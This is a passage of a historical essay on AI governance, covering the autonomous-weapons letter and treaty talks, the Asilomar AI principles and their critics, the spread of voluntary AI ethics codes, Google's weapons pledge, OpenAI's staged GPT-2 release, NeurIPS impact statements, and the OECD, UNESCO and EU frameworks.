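In July 2015 the institute published another open letter, calling for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, presented the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. By the end of the year, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and over 17,000 other people had signed it. The researchers included Horvitz, Hassabis, Facebook's Yann LeCun and six past presidents of AAAI.

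Selman had guessed that researchers might agree on such a ban, and many did. But governments decide which weapons their forces use, so researchers could only set a norm for themselves and press for a law. In June 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge whose signatories agreed that people should never let a machine decide to kill someone. The institute counts 5,218 signatures.

Governments were discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Human Rights Watch (2019), which campaigns for a ban, reports that the talks became formal in 2016, the year after the letter. This implies that informal talks had come first, so the letter at most strengthened an existing process. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In August 2019 Russia and the United States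 called negotiations on a new treaty "premature".

Support grew elsewhere. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), and the ICRC (2024) noted that 164 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Yet the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York in September 2026 were still asking for negotiations to begin. That month's report from the Geneva expert group was weaker than most members wanted. Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed Russia, the United States and some other states for cutting the report's references to ethics, the design of the weapons and the predictability of their behaviour.

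The convention's members met again in November 2026 for a review conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the central sentence of the draft through the week:

1. At first, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. On Friday afternoon, delegates considered a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law.
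3. During the night, the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning, the members were to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions.
5. By half past three, after Russia had reportedly objected to those words, they were to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The 128 member states gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Tegmark called it "an empty agreement", and the institute titled its statement "We must take the issue elsewhere".

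The most likely place to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons is the UN General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* reported that Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, had already proposed negotiating there and called the Geneva process "a dead end" because of its consensus rule. Most states at the conference where he spoke agreed, but Britain, Japan and the United States were among those that preferred Geneva. Moving to the General Assembly could prevent a single state from blocking a treaty, but supporters of a ban would still face the problem that the treaty would not bind states that refused to join.

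### Drafting the 23 principles

The Asilomar conference on AI ran from 5 to 8 January 2017. Its organisers wanted to discover the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how they went about it:

1. They reviewed reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage it.
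2. They looked for overlaps and reduced the list to a set of draft principles.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, and revised the draft heavily in response.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They suggested new principles, better wording and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle.
5. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90 per cent.

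The AI researchers could judge each principle separately. In that respect their procedure was more careful than the one used in 1975, when the biologists approved a whole draft by a show of hands and left the organisers to rewrite it. But the 90 per cent threshold favoured principles that hardly anyone could object to, because in a group of 100, eleven people could remove a principle by withholding support. The institute's account does not include the rejected versions, which would have shown where the participants disagreed.

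Blue and Hogan put the number of participants at over 1,000, while the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* gives a figure of more than 100. The lower figure is much more plausible because Blue and Hogan themselves describe the meeting as an invitation-only workshop, and the conference before it had about 80 participants. Blue and Hogan may have confused participants with signatories. Over 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). About a hundred invited people therefore settled the text, which thousands of others could accept or ignore but not change.

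### What the principles cover

The first five principles, whose full text appears in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), deal with research. Under these principles, the goal of research is "beneficial intelligence", and investment in AI should come with money for studying how to keep it beneficial, in economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. The signatories also wanted researchers to talk to policy-makers and trust one another, and competing teams to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.

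Thirteen principles on ethics and values follow, some of which concern safety and explanation. For example, investigators should be able to find out why a system caused harm, and an autonomous system that takes part in a court's decision should give reasons that a competent person can check. The principle on courts covers only how such systems should behave, not whether courts should use them at all, which Richard Gregory had called a moral question.

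Other principles in this group cover privacy, shared prosperity and human control over which decisions to delegate. The *value alignment* principle says that designers should be able to assure that a highly autonomous system's goals and behaviour match human values. Anca Dragan of Berkeley, who signed the principles, said that robots will not revolt but will optimise whatever people tell them to, so people had better ask for the world they actually want. Francesca Rossi, a researcher at IBM, thought the principle should also cover systems that only advise a human decision-maker.

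The last five of the 23 principles concern the longer term, including catastrophic risks and machines far more intelligent than people. The three principles on personal data and liberty, catastrophic risks, and self-improving systems use the word "must", while nearly all the others use "should". The principles don't specify who would check compliance or set any penalty.

### Four principles in detail

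The principle on weapons reads in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It is weaker than the 2015 letter, whose signatories wanted a ban. A country could use such weapons without entering an arms race, and the sentence does not identify who should hold back. Walsh supported it because he expected armies to start with "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike most of the others, this principle can be tested against events, and it appears to have failed so far. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross declared that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

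In the *capability caution* principle, the signatories agreed to avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there was no consensus on those limits. The principle departed markedly from the AAAI panel's scepticism in 2009. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compared it to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case. He argued that if people prepare for AI of the greatest possible ability and it never arrives, they will still be in a very good position.

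Dan Weld of the University of Washington also signed. He agreed with the literal statement, but it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He was far more worried about job losses and about a terrorist who might program an AI system to kill.

The disagreement is about how much preparation would take away from other work. Yampolskiy's argument works if preparation takes few resources, while Weld feared that worry about distant machines would draw attention from nearer dangers. Weld read too much into the principle, which doesn't mention timing, but he was right that it is lopsided. The signatories warned against assuming that AI has limits, but not against assuming that it will advance quickly.

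*Recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own design, is the process behind an intelligence explosion. The signatories agreed that systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Of all the principles, this is the closest to the biologists' rules, because it requires special precautions for a particular type of work. Unlike the biologists, who specified air locks, filters and weakened bacteria, the AI researchers did not say what the measures should be. The principle covers systems "designed" to improve themselves, so it might not cover a system that learned to do so unexpectedly. It is also unclear whether it covers a company whose engineers use one model to help build the next.

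Under the *common good* principle, people should develop superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". The principle limits the purpose of the work but not who may do it, so a single company could build a superintelligence in secret and still claim to comply if it said it meant to benefit everyone. Nobody has the job of deciding which ideals are widely shared or whether a developer is serving them.

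### The meetings of 1975 and 2017 compared

| | Biologists, 1975 | AI researchers, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A new technique, planned experiments that might be hazardous, and a moratorium that scientists wanted to end | Growing public interest in AI and a sense of responsibility among its developers; no moratorium |
| Specificity | Four levels of containment, with types of experiment assigned to each and some deferred | 23 general statements, with no levels and no list of work to defer |
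| Funder's power | NIH paid for most of the American research and could withdraw its grants | The institute's grants of about $7 million went to safety research, and companies paid for their own AI |
| Commercial interest | A few company scientists attended, and Stanford had applied for a patent | Leading figures from AI companies spoke at the meeting and signed the principles |

Vagueness and the lack of a powerful funder together made the 2017 principles hard to enforce. In 1975 a biologist could look up what kind of laboratory was required for cloning monkey DNA, and a colleague could see whether the work was taking place there. Nobody could use the 2017 principles to decide whether a particular AI experiment should go ahead. Even if the participants had written precise rules, the institute had no power over a company that ignored them, since it could withhold grants only from researchers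 who wanted them.

Blue and Hogan regard commercial interest as the decisive difference. They cite Paul Berg's advice to agree on rules with the public before companies dominate a field. The advice suits AI well, but it does not mean the organisers should have excluded companies. Companies were doing much of the most advanced work, and principles written only by university researchers would have had even less chance of affecting it. The biologists had likewise invited the people doing the experiments.

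The AI researchers who met in 2017 borrowed the biologists' 1975 meeting place, and the reputation that came with it, more clearly than their method. The surveys and the 90 per cent threshold had no counterpart in 1975. People connected the two meetings only indirectly. Horvitz and Selman, who had taken the 2009 panel to Asilomar, both helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Selman spoke again in 2017. Neither the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the principles nor its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions the biologists, and the newsletter presents the meeting as the next step after Puerto Rico.

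### Blue and Hogan's critique

Blue and Hogan make three criticisms of the principles. The first is that the institute used them to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority today. They argue that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from harm AI was already causing, such as discrimination, surveillance and environmental damage. Researchers had documented these problems, and remedies were available.

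Blue and Hogan's second criticism is that the public could read the results but had no say in the agenda. They also list prominent critics of AI who were missing from both the conference and the list of signatories, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. Their third criticism is that the process strengthened industry's control by letting people with money in AI define responsible AI. They cite Google's later dismissal of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics there, as evidence that principles do little to restrain companies.

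Critics also fault the drafting of the Asilomar principles. The first principle contrasts "undirected" with "beneficial" intelligence, although undirected intelligence can be beneficial and firmly controlled intelligence can do harm. The privacy principle gives people rights over data they generate, but not over data that others collect about them.

The organisers had stated the more modest hope that the principles would provide "material for vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals", and they defended invitation-only meetings of experts as a way to improve common understanding. For a text meant to start a discussion, the guest list is a stronger objection than the lack of enforcement, because the people at the meeting decided what the discussion would be about.

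The first charge is only partly fair to the text. Eighteen of the 23 principles are outside the longer-term group, and several deal with privacy, explanation and the sharing of wealth. Bengio, one of the best-known signatories, chose to comment on inequality, arguing that a more equal society would be less likely to misuse AI. Blue and Hogan also say that much of the conference was about ways to get around regulation, but the session on law that they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties. They are right, however, that none of the principles mentions discrimination or the environment, and it is reasonable to suspect that the missing critics would have raised both.

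### Later use of the principles

Eventually 5,720 people signed the principles, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2018) called the principles the most widely adopted of their kind and named research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI among those who had endorsed them. These leaders signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

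In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced ACR 215, a resolution supporting the principles. He said in Techwire's *Kiley* that AI was going to "shake the foundations of just about every policy area", and that the legislature had so far considered it only in narrow ways. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and dates the final vote, in the State Senate, to 30 August. Nobody in either house voted against it. The resolution made the principles "guiding values" for AI policy but created no duties.

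A nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, followed in June 2023. It described the 3,923 other signatories as "leaders in government, industry, and academia", although the institute had invited any concerned citizen to sign. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 on 14 August. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee nine days later, and it got no further.

The hearing on the second resolution suggests that the principles required little of anyone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) lists no organisation for or against the resolution. The same analysis mentions two bills from that year that would have had concrete effects, one to create a state office for AI and the other to regulate automated decision tools. Both had stalled in committees that review the cost of legislation.

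The Future of Life Institute cited the principles again in its March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* describes them as formative for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. Blue and Hogan consider the principles harmful but also believe they set the agenda for later lists. Some influence is likely, since both promoters and critics see it. But neither side identifies a later code that adopted a particular principle, and IEEE had begun its own work on the ethics of autonomous systems the year before the Asilomar meeting.

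## Voluntary AI principles multiply, 2016 to 2020

The Asilomar AI Principles were one early list among hundreds. *Soft law 2.0* counts 20 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2014, and 634 by the end of 2019. Companies, engineering societies, trade unions, human rights groups and governments published principles for developing AI that used many of the same words. Jessica Fjeld, who led a comparison of 36 such documents, told Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that they had been coming out rapidly.

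### Why so many groups wrote principles

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, trace the debate on AI ethics to an early recognition that systems trained on casually chosen data, such as past hiring decisions, would reproduce racial and gender bias and might amplify it.

Legislators were reluctant to regulate AI. In April 2018 a committee of Britain's House of Lords concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and asked for a voluntary code. That month the European Commission promised guidelines, although many members of the European Parliament had wanted new rules. Without AI-specific laws, any organisation could propose its own principles.

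Each kind of organisation had its own reasons for publishing AI principles. IEEE, an engineering society that already wrote standards, began a guide to the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016. According to Marchant, the second draft ran to more than 250 pages, and IEEE also approved work on fourteen technical standards. Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other large companies founded the Partnership on AI to share good practice, and later admitted groups such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, promised "ethics by design". It also promoted "voluntary, industry-led" standards in the same statement, so its principles were partly an argument for leaving the rules to industry.

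Campaigners wanted to shape the debate before companies set its terms. Two rights groups, Amnesty and Access Now, issued the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, published ten AI principles.

Another reason principles multiplied was that they were easy to produce. *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) describes such statements as "relatively low cost and low commitment". It is harder to work out what a word like "justice" requires in a particular setting and to build an organisation able to deliver it.

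### Three surveys

By 2019 there were so many documents that researchers began to survey them. Anna Jobin and two Zurich bioethicists, Ienca and Vayena, published one such survey in September 2019. They went through existing collections of links, searched Google, and followed up references in the documents they found. They stopped on 23 April 2019 with 84 documents, which two of the researchers read and labelled independently. Ienca and Vayena (2020) extended the survey in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe.

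The team sorted the documents' contents into eleven principles, five of which appeared in more than half of them: transparency (73 of the 84), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Sustainability appeared in 14 and solidarity in 6. The team read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so it missed documents published only in Chinese, for example. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for more than a third, and no African or South American country had issued any.

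Fjeld and her colleagues published their comparison in January 2020. They chose 36 prominent documents by hand, to include different kinds of author and different parts of the world, and grouped the contents under eight themes:

- privacy;
- accountability;
- safety and security;
- transparency and explainability;
- fairness and non-discrimination;
- human control of technology;
- professional responsibility;
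- promotion of human values.

Fairness appeared in all 36 documents, and the newer ones tended to cover more of the eight themes. Fjeld singled out this convergence. The two teams' results differ partly because they chose their documents differently. A hand-picked set of prominent texts is likely to look more uniform than all the documents a search finds.

The third survey, by Gutierrez and Marchant of Arizona State University, appeared in 2021 and was much wider. They included any soft law on AI published by the end of 2019, such as technical standards and certification schemes. They found the 634 programmes mentioned above and sorted them into seven types. In their article for Brookings, they dated about 90 per cent of the programmes to the years 2017 to 2019.

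| Type of programme | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation or strategy | 344 | 54% |
| Principles | 158 | 25% |
| Standards | 60 | 9% |
| Professional guidelines or codes of conduct | 23 | 4% |
| Partnerships | 21 | 3% |
| Certification or voluntary programme | 16 | 3% |
| Voluntary moratorium or ban | 12 | 2% |

The biologists of 1974 began with a moratorium, but only 12 of the 634 AI programmes included a call to stop an activity. Only about 30 per cent had a public means of enforcement, and even that count is generous, since staff training or an internal committee could qualify.

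Gutierrez and Marchant also found large regional differences in who produced soft law programmes. In Europe, governments acting alone produced about half of them and private companies acting alone barely 1 per cent. In the United States, each produced a little under a quarter.

### What "transparency" asks for

Transparency was the most common principle in the 2019 survey, and the people who endorsed it wanted quite different things. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loans and turns somebody down. The bank could satisfy one or another of the published guidelines in any of these ways:

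| What the bank does | What the rejected applicant learns |
|---|---|
| Discloses that it uses AI | A program took part in the decision |
| Describes the data it uses | The program looked at, say, income and past loans |
| Explains the decision in plain language | Two missed payments last year made the difference |
| Publishes its source code | Very little, because the system learned its rules from data and the programmers did not write them |
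| Lets an outside auditor examine the system | Nothing directly, though the auditor may find that the bank turns down some groups unfairly |

Published AI principles differ in how they treat transparency. The 2017 Asilomar principle on failure transparency covers only systems that cause harm. The members of the Partnership on AI wanted people to be able to understand and interpret how systems work. Google promised "relevant explanations" and a chance to appeal, but only where "appropriate". It used the word "transparency" for its handling of personal data.

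Organisations' preferences partly followed their interests. The Zurich team found that data-protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. A company that builds an explanation tool can judge for itself whether the tool works, whereas an audit gives an outsider power over the company.

When Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise with 116 documents in 2020, they found the same pattern, with guidelines that agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice". The number of organisations endorsing transparency is therefore poor evidence of a shared norm. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), a later review, extended the count to 200 documents, but counting more documents cannot determine which of the five things the bank should do.

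A few organisations did promise something specific enough to test.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Project Maven was a US military programme in which Google's AI analysed drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reports in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Digital Trends reports more than 4,000 signatures. Google said it would not renew the contract. On 7 June Pichai announced seven AI principles, which he called "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

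Most of the seven principles resembled everybody else's. Google's *AI Principles* also contained a less common element, a list of four kinds of technology that the company would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, though Google would accept a risk of harm if the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people;
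- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's pledge not to use AI for weapons left room for other military work. AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) quotes Pichai as saying that Google would continue to work with the military "in many other areas", including cybersecurity and training. Project Maven, which sorted drone footage, was not itself a weapon, so the pledge might not have ruled it out. In 2021, while the pledge was in force, Google signed the Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) says the project supplies Israel's military with advanced AI tools. A general-purpose service can help an army even if its principal purpose is not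 to cause injury.

Google also decided for itself what the pledge meant. In March 2019 it appointed an outside advisory council on AI, but employees objected to one of the members, and Google cancelled the council within ten days of appointing it.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the four exclusions. Fortune (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. In Google's *Responsible AI*, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika referred to "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said democracies should lead it. They also argued that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025).

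In 2018, Google's *AI Principles* used international law and human rights to define products that the company would refuse to make. The 2025 version still mentions both, but instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep Google's work in line with them. An outsider could argue that a product broke the old rule, but would find it much harder to show that the company's oversight is not "appropriate".

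The campaign group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google's 2018 text ended with a warning that the list "may evolve", so the company can't fairly be accused of breaking its terms. But the pledge had helped to end a staff revolt, and employees who relied on it got nothing in return when Google removed it.

In April 2026 Google announced a deal with the Pentagon for classified work. On 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). In June a Google director resigned over the company's military contracts, as Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. In October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left because she did not want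 to work for a company that would help kill people.

Alex Turner, another researcher, had tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner reports that Hassabis insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". That cannot be true of the period since 2018, because Google acknowledges in its report on responsible AI that it updated them in 2025 (Google, 2026).

The 2026 protests did not end a contract, as the 2018 protests had. One likely reason is that seven other companies had signed similar agreements by May 2026, so the Pentagon had alternatives to Google, and Google had to worry about rivals.

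### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI said in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. The first prominent case came on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it, often fluently, by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam and abuse in bulk, so it published only a small version, about a twelfth the size of the full model, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

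OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the complete model on 5 November 2019. Between releases, it looked for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers access. A team at Cornell University found that readers judged text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

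Many AI researchers objected from the beginning to OpenAI's decision to withhold its model. Some accused it of seeking publicity by making the model sound dangerous, and others complained that nobody could check its results. OpenAI also could not stop others from releasing a similar model. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of similar size, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. They had made no promise to OpenAI and did not find its reasons for waiting persuasive.

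OpenAI delayed the full release as it had said it would, which gave researchers time to study the model before everyone had it. As with the biologists' precautions, it is hard to establish whether the delay prevented any harm. The full model caused no known disaster after its release in November 2019, so the danger was probably small all along. The biologists, however, had secured a pause across their whole field, while OpenAI's delay applied only to its own work.

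OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it. This brought in money and let the company cut off customers who misused the model. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive counted. OpenAI did not publish another language model for anyone to download until August 2025.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had the same kind of power over researchers as the medical journals that made them register trials. Marchant's essay for the Carnegie Council cites another precedent, in which leading journals require stem-cell researchers to show that they have followed agreed standards. In March 2018 a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht proposed that reviewers in their own field require authors to describe the likely harms of their work as well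 as its benefits.

In 2020, NeurIPS adopted a mild form of the idea by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Researchers whose work was purely theoretical could write that they foresaw no such consequences, and the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Separately, reviewers could refer a paper to specialists in ethics.

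The organisers received more than 9,000 papers and reported that only about 9 per cent lacked the section. They rejected four papers on ethical grounds after a special review and conditionally accepted seven others.

The high response shows how quickly a gatekeeper can change what researchers do, although this one had asked for very little. An author could comply by writing a few sentences about how better image recognition might help doctors and also help governments spy on people. Reviewers had no agreed way to tell a thoughtful statement from an empty one. Many authors had never had to predict the social effects of an algorithm, and may not have been the right people to do it.

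After one year, in 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist that asked authors, among other things, whether they had discussed possible negative effects. Authors could answer no if they gave a reason. This relaxed the self-assessment, but NeurIPS kept the ethics reviews, in which someone other than the author made a judgement.

### Ethics washing or groundwork for law?

Critics call it *ethics washing* when an organisation talks about ethics to look responsible while changing little, or to avoid legislation. Ienca and Vayena thought the danger was particularly relevant to companies, because their conflict of interest could lead them to promote self-regulation to "bypass or obviate mandatory governance".

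The accusation contains two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The claim that principles alone change little has good support. Most programmes in the Arizona database had no public mechanism for carrying them out, and Google dropped its most specific promise when military work became more attractive. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and two colleagues at North Carolina State University asked 63 students and 105 professional software developers how they would handle ethical problems at work. Instructing some of them to consider a professional code of ethics made no detectable difference to their answers. Answers to hypothetical cases are an imperfect guide to conduct, but the result is consistent with the other evidence.

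It is harder to show that principles kept legislators from regulating AI. The trade association's support for voluntary standards shows what the industry wanted, but not that it succeeded. The House of Lords committee cited testimony about the pacing problem, and Marchant's account of its reasoning gives no role to companies' promises.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, was one of 52 members of the expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. In April 2019 he criticized industry's influence on the guidelines and described the result as ethics washing. He said he had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that colleagues had insisted on softening them into concerns. These included autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state.

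Defenders reply that voluntary principles help prepare for legislation, which some of the people who asked for them intended from the start. The House of Lords committee wrote that its proposed code "could provide the basis for statutory regulation" if Parliament later needed one, and the European Commission said that self-regulation could supply "a first set of benchmarks". Ienca and Vayena, though suspicious of companies, treated the five most common principles as priorities for binding rules. They also warned that legislators who copied the guidelines might copy their gaps, such as the neglect of sustainability.

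The European guidelines are the best evidence that principles influenced law, because the preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to them by name. The Act also restores one of Metzinger's red lines by banning certain forms of social scoring, but it leaves out the other because it exempts military uses. In this case the principles did influence legislation, as defenders had argued, even though the drafters had weakened the text, as critics had said.

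Hadfield and Clark argue that almost every government that has tried to regulate AI has relied on outside standard-setting organisations to turn general requirements into technical ones. Clark works for the AI company Anthropic, and both want governments to license private regulators instead, so they have a remedy to promote. But their point matters to both sides of the dispute. If a law requires transparency and an industry committee decides what that means, people much like those who wrote the voluntary principles end up deciding what the bank owes the rejected applicant.

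Company pledges are less plausible than official guidelines as groundwork for law, but they had some value. Google's list of exclusions gave employees and campaigners a text to cite against the company, and Google's later decision to delete it suggests that the list had some force. Still, a company could drop its pledges whenever it chose. A government would find it harder to withdraw from principles it had adopted jointly with others, and in May 2019 the members of the OECD agreed on a set.

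## Governments agree on shared principles and begin to legislate, 2019 to 2022

On 22 May 2019 governments adopted a joint set of AI principles for the first time. The OECD counted 42 participating governments, those of its 36 member countries plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Researchers and companies, who had written many of the earlier lists of principles, helped with this one, but governments made the final decisions.

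### The OECD principles and the G20

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) took a year to draft, according to its background notes. In May 2018 a committee of national officials decided to convene a group of experts. The group, which had more than 50 members from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The officials then turned the group's paper into a draft recommendation, approved it in mid-March and passed it to ministers.

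The first half consists of five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI systems:

- AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy.
- People should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to understand and challenge its results.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their working lives, including under foreseeable misuse.
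- Those who develop and run AI should be accountable for how it works.

These subjects were already common in company and campaign documents, but the OECD's text is more specific than many of them. Under it, a bank that uses AI to turn down a loan should give the applicant information in plain language and a way to contest the result. The text qualifies this duty with phrases such as "appropriate to the context", which leave the bank to judge how much to explain.

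The second half, addressed to governments, covers investment in research, shared data and computing, adaptable regulation, help for workers whose jobs change, and international cooperation. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, though members expect one another to do their best to carry it out. In February 2020, the OECD opened an online observatory where countries can compare their AI policies.

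The G20 includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, none of which belongs to the OECD. Its ministers took up the principles in Japan on 9 June 2019, eighteen days after the OECD adopted them. The G20 (2019) declared that it "supports" the five principles, which are standards for the people who make and use AI, but only "takes note of" the recommendations on national policy. The ministers also said in their joint statement that the principles were non-binding.

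Five years later the OECD reviewed its recommendation and concluded that countries were implementing it, though the OECD had an interest in finding its own work useful. The review and the spread of generative AI led members to revise it in May 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. By then the recommendation had 47 adherents, including the EU (OECD, 2024). The next review is due within five years of that revision, and later ones may be ten years apart.

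### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted a standing body as well as a text, and in December 2018 they proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The proposal led to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which launched in June 2020 with fifteen founding members, including India, Japan, the United States and the EU. The American government had worried that the body would hamper innovation, and joined only a few weeks before the launch, partly to offer an alternative to China's approach.

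GPAI was set up to turn principles into practical projects. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported their work, and the OECD provided the secretariat. GPAI could publish reports and run pilot projects but had no authority to set rules or carry out inspections.

Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, complain that the interests of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, controlled GPAI, and that it had done little more than express support for international governance. The second criticism is harsh on the working groups, which produced research, but GPAI never gained the standing of the climate panel. In July 2024 it merged with the OECD's own AI programme.

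### UNESCO's wider membership

The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Most African, Asian and Latin American countries had played no part in the OECD's text. The United States did not take part in the UNESCO adoption because it had left the agency at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023.

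The recommendation reflects the wider membership. Alongside familiar principles such as transparency and fairness, it has eleven chapters on policy areas, including the environment, gender, culture, and the position of poorer countries, subjects that earlier lists had mostly neglected. The members also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that as a rule people should not leave life-and-death decisions to machines.

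China and Russia both accepted the sentence on mass surveillance in UNESCO's recommendation, but neither dismantled its surveillance systems. A government risks very little by agreeing to a recommendation, so the number of states that accepted it is weak evidence of a shared norm against mass surveillance.

UNESCO follows up through reports and advice. Members report every four years on what they have done. UNESCO also created two tools, a readiness assessment and an ethical impact assessment. In the first, a country reviews its laws, institutions and skills to find out what it lacks. Public bodies can use the second to examine a particular AI system before buying or using it. The readiness assessment is probably more useful to a country with few AI specialists, since it produces a list of things to do. Neither tool lets UNESCO compel a government or a company to change course.

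### From ethics guidelines to the EU's AI Act

The European Union went furthest in turning principles into law. In April 2019, its 52-member expert group published voluntary ethics guidelines that set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines included a long list of questions that developers could use to check their own systems. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had criticised the group's drafting.

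Three months later Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for president of the European Commission, promised the European Parliament legislation on AI. Her promise did more to start the law than any failure of the guidelines, which developers had barely begun to try out. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use:

| Risk | Examples | Proposed treatment |
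|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring by public authorities | Ban |
| High | Sorting job applications, marking exams, credit scoring, safety parts of machines | Detailed duties before sale and during use |
| Limited | Chatbots, artificial images that look real | Notice that AI is involved |
| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | No new duties |

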